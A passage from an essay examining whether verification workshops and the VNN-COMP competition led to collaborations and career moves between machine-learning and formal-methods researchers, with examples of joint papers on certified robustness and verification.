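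To guarantee this, they average the classifier's scores over many copies of the input, in which each visible feature survives with probability $\lambda$. An extra feature can only make a difference in the copies where it survives, so it moves any score between 0 and 1 by at most $\lambda$. The gap between the top two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, then shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per feature, and $r$ extra features cannot change the class if

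$$r < \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2\lambda} .$$

With a gap of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1/8$, the answer does not change under any three additions. The averaging is related to randomized smoothing, which comes from machine learning, and stability is a property that a logician can state exactly.

The fourth joint paper, at SAIV in 2024, uses a vision-language model to define words such as "wheels" for a verifier. Of the seven authors dblp lists, only Anirban Roy is from machine learning. He worked alongside his co-author Susmit Jha at SRI International, a research institute in California. Five of the seven, including Jha, had chaired, reviewed for or written for FoMLAS two years earlier. FoMLAS may therefore have helped bring together the team's formal-methods researchers, but the link to machine learning more likely came through SRI.

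### A paper that the counting rule leaves out

Wu, Barrett, Singh, Nina Narodytska and Mahmood Sharif presented a paper in Haifa about networks that schedule jobs on a cluster of computers. One property they wanted to verify is strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain by misreporting what their jobs need. If $T(q)$ is the time at which a user's job finishes after request $q$, a simple version is

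$$T(q_{\text{true}}) \le T(q_{\text{false}}) \quad \text{for every false request } q_{\text{false}} .$$

A verifier has to compare two runs of the same scheduler, and some of the properties in the paper also span several scheduling steps. The team's tool, vegas, combines abstraction and solvers with proof transfer, the subject of Singh's talk in Baltimore ten days earlier.

This is the kind of exchange that the workshops were meant to encourage, but it does not count as a joint paper because Singh's home community is "both", Sharif works on computer security, and the other three come from formal methods. The programme alone is also weak evidence of how a collaboration began. ICML listed Singh's employers in 2023 as Illinois and VMware Research, where Narodytska also worked, so the two may well have met at work.

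### The competition reports as joint work

VNN-COMP's yearly reports have co-authors from more institutions than any of these papers. The 2025 competition's 11 organisers, who were at eight institutions in four countries, also co-wrote its report. They form 55 pairs of co-authors, 52 of them across institutions. Xue's paper has three pairs, all within one university.

Hardly any of the competition's 55 co-author pairs join researchers from different fields, although the number of pairs alone would make it the biggest success of the whole effort. Counting Konstantin Kaulen as a machine-learning researcher would add at most ten cross-field pairs. Organisers also divide the work, some running the tools and others handling benchmarks or the report, so they need not share a research question.

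The contest may have led indirectly to a collaboration between RWTH Aachen and the α,β-CROWN team. Christopher Brix, of RWTH Aachen, had helped run the contest since 2022, and by 2024 the team's institutions included his university, though nobody seems to have described how the collaboration began.

### One collaboration with the right dates

A paper presented at a meeting cannot be a result of that meeting, because its authors were already working together. The four joint papers in the table could only have come out of earlier meetings. Collaborations that began at the meetings are more likely to be found among papers people wrote together after appearing on the same programmes.

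Lomuscio's work with a group of machine-learning researchers is the best example of ties between the two communities. In March 2019 he ran VNN19 with Barrett, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind gave one of the two invited talks. Speakers at SRML in October 2021 included Alessandro De Palma, then at Oxford, and Patrick Henriksen, from Lomuscio's group at Imperial College. In Baltimore in 2022, De Palma, Dvijotham, Rudy Bunel, M. Pawan Kumar and Robert Stanforth had a paper on certified training, and Lomuscio and Henriksen had another on networks that are easier to verify.

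In May 2023 the same five machine-learning researchers released a paper with Lomuscio, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which appeared at ICLR the next year. It concerns the penalty that certified training should minimise. An attack on a training image gives a penalty that may be too low, while interval bounds give one that is usually much too high. One of the proposed methods mixes the two:

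$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

If the attack gives 0.2 and the bound gives 1.0, then $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.4. Raising $\alpha$ tends to make the trained network easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images, so a developer can set the trade-off with a single number.

These people had several chances to talk at the meetings before they wrote together. But Imperial College and DeepMind are both in London, and researchers in such a small field would have known each other's papers anyway. Lomuscio's classification is also debatable, and anyone who places him under "both" has to remove this paper from the list.

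### Seven careers

The next table lists seven people who organised, competed at or spoke at the meetings. The last column shows whether a group from the other field later hired them.

| Researcher | Home community | Doctorate | Later posts | Hired by the other field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan Zhang | Machine learning | UCLA | Carnegie Mellon, Illinois | No |
| Rudy Bunel | Machine learning | Oxford | DeepMind | No |
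| Alessandro De Palma | Machine learning | Oxford | Inria and École Normale Supérieure, Paris | Yes |
| Haoze Wu | Formal methods | Stanford | Amherst College | No |
| Hoang-Dung Tran | Formal methods | Vanderbilt | Nebraska–Lincoln | No |
| Gagandeep Singh | Both | ETH Zurich | VMware Research, Illinois | Cannot be classified |
| Mark Müller | Both | ETH Zurich | LogicStar, a software company | Cannot be classified |

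Programmes and committee lists are an imperfect guide to careers. The 2022 volume containing the FoMLAS papers lists Tran at Nebraska on the FoMLAS committee and at Vanderbilt on the committee of the other workshop in the volume. Seven prominent people are also not a fair sample. Someone who attended one FoMLAS as a student and then took a job in a machine-learning group would be easy to miss.

Most of the seven stayed close to the field they started in. Zhang did his doctorate with Cho-Jui Hsieh and then worked with Zico Kolter, both from machine learning, before joining the faculty at Illinois. Singh also teaches there, so the university now has a leading researcher from bound propagation and another from abstract interpretation. If the two work together, their shared campus would explain it as well as any workshop. Bunel moved from a university to a company without changing fields. Wu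 went from one of the best-known formal-methods groups to a small liberal arts college and still helps organise VNN-COMP.

Only De Palma clearly moved from one community to the other. After his talk at SRML and his paper in Baltimore, he went to the Paris institutions where Caterina Urban works. In October 2024 he and Urban released *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* with Serge Durand, Zakaria Chihani and François Terrier. They asked whether certified training can also protect a network against ordinary attacks. This is a machine-learning question, and several of them came from formal methods. Durand also had a paper in Baltimore in 2022.

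Urban's work with De Palma is an exception to the "minimal dialogue" she complained about that same month in the keynote listed by SPLASH (2024). It is consistent with her complaint, which described most of the research rather than all of it, and working across the gap may have helped her see it more clearly.

The seven include no move in the other direction, from a formal-methods doctorate to a machine-learning group. One appointment is too few to suggest a pattern. Readers of the workshops' programmes might expect moves in this direction, because formal-methods researchers were the ones who travelled to ICML, but presenting a poster to another field is much easier than getting a job in it.

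### Did the meetings cause any of this?

Much of the contact predated the 2022 workshops. Of the ten people who had a role at both, five (Bak, Jana, Johnson, Liu and Tran) had been on SRML's programme the previous October. The organisers of these meetings tended to invite people they knew, so a shared name on two programmes may reflect an existing friendship.

In three of the four joint papers, the authors from the two fields had the same employer (Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania or SRI). Only the paper on distribution shifts linked a formal-methods group at one university with a machine-learning group at another. Its authors included Barrett and Păsăreanu, regulars at FoMLAS, but the Pennsylvania researchers had no known role there.

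Funding is another possible cause. Brix and colleagues acknowledge ten American awards in their review of the competition. Four came from the Air Force, one from the Navy, four from the National Science Foundation and one from Assured Autonomy, a programme on the safety of machines that learn, run by the defence research agency DARPA. The DARPA contract number contains an 18, for the 2018 fiscal year, so the money was in place before VNN19 and the first VNN-COMP. A programme like this pays several groups to work on related problems and usually gathers them for progress meetings, so its members could have met without any workshop at CAV. Brix and colleagues do not specify which of the five co-authors held which award, and there is no sign that the programme paid for the four joint papers.

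Funders also held open-ended meetings. NSF (2022) invited researchers in AI, machine learning, formal methods and programming languages to a workshop on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems. The workshop was meant mainly to produce a report on research questions. People who might apply for the next grant have good reason to attend such a meeting and look for partners there.

First-hand statements could settle the matter, but they are scarce. Lukina and colleagues ran WOLVERINE in 2022 with "a hope to spark new interdisciplinary collaborations", but such hopes are common in calls for participation. The organisers of the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar went further and credited the 2018 seminar with collaborations, but they named none. No researcher appears to have said publicly that FoMLAS, WFVML, SAIV or VNN-COMP led to a particular paper or job.

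A proper test would compare pairs of researchers who attended the same meeting with similar pairs who did not, and check which pairs later wrote papers together. The attendance lists needed for this don't exist, and with so few joint papers the result would be uncertain anyway. It would be quicker to ask De Palma, Lomuscio and Urban how they came to work together.
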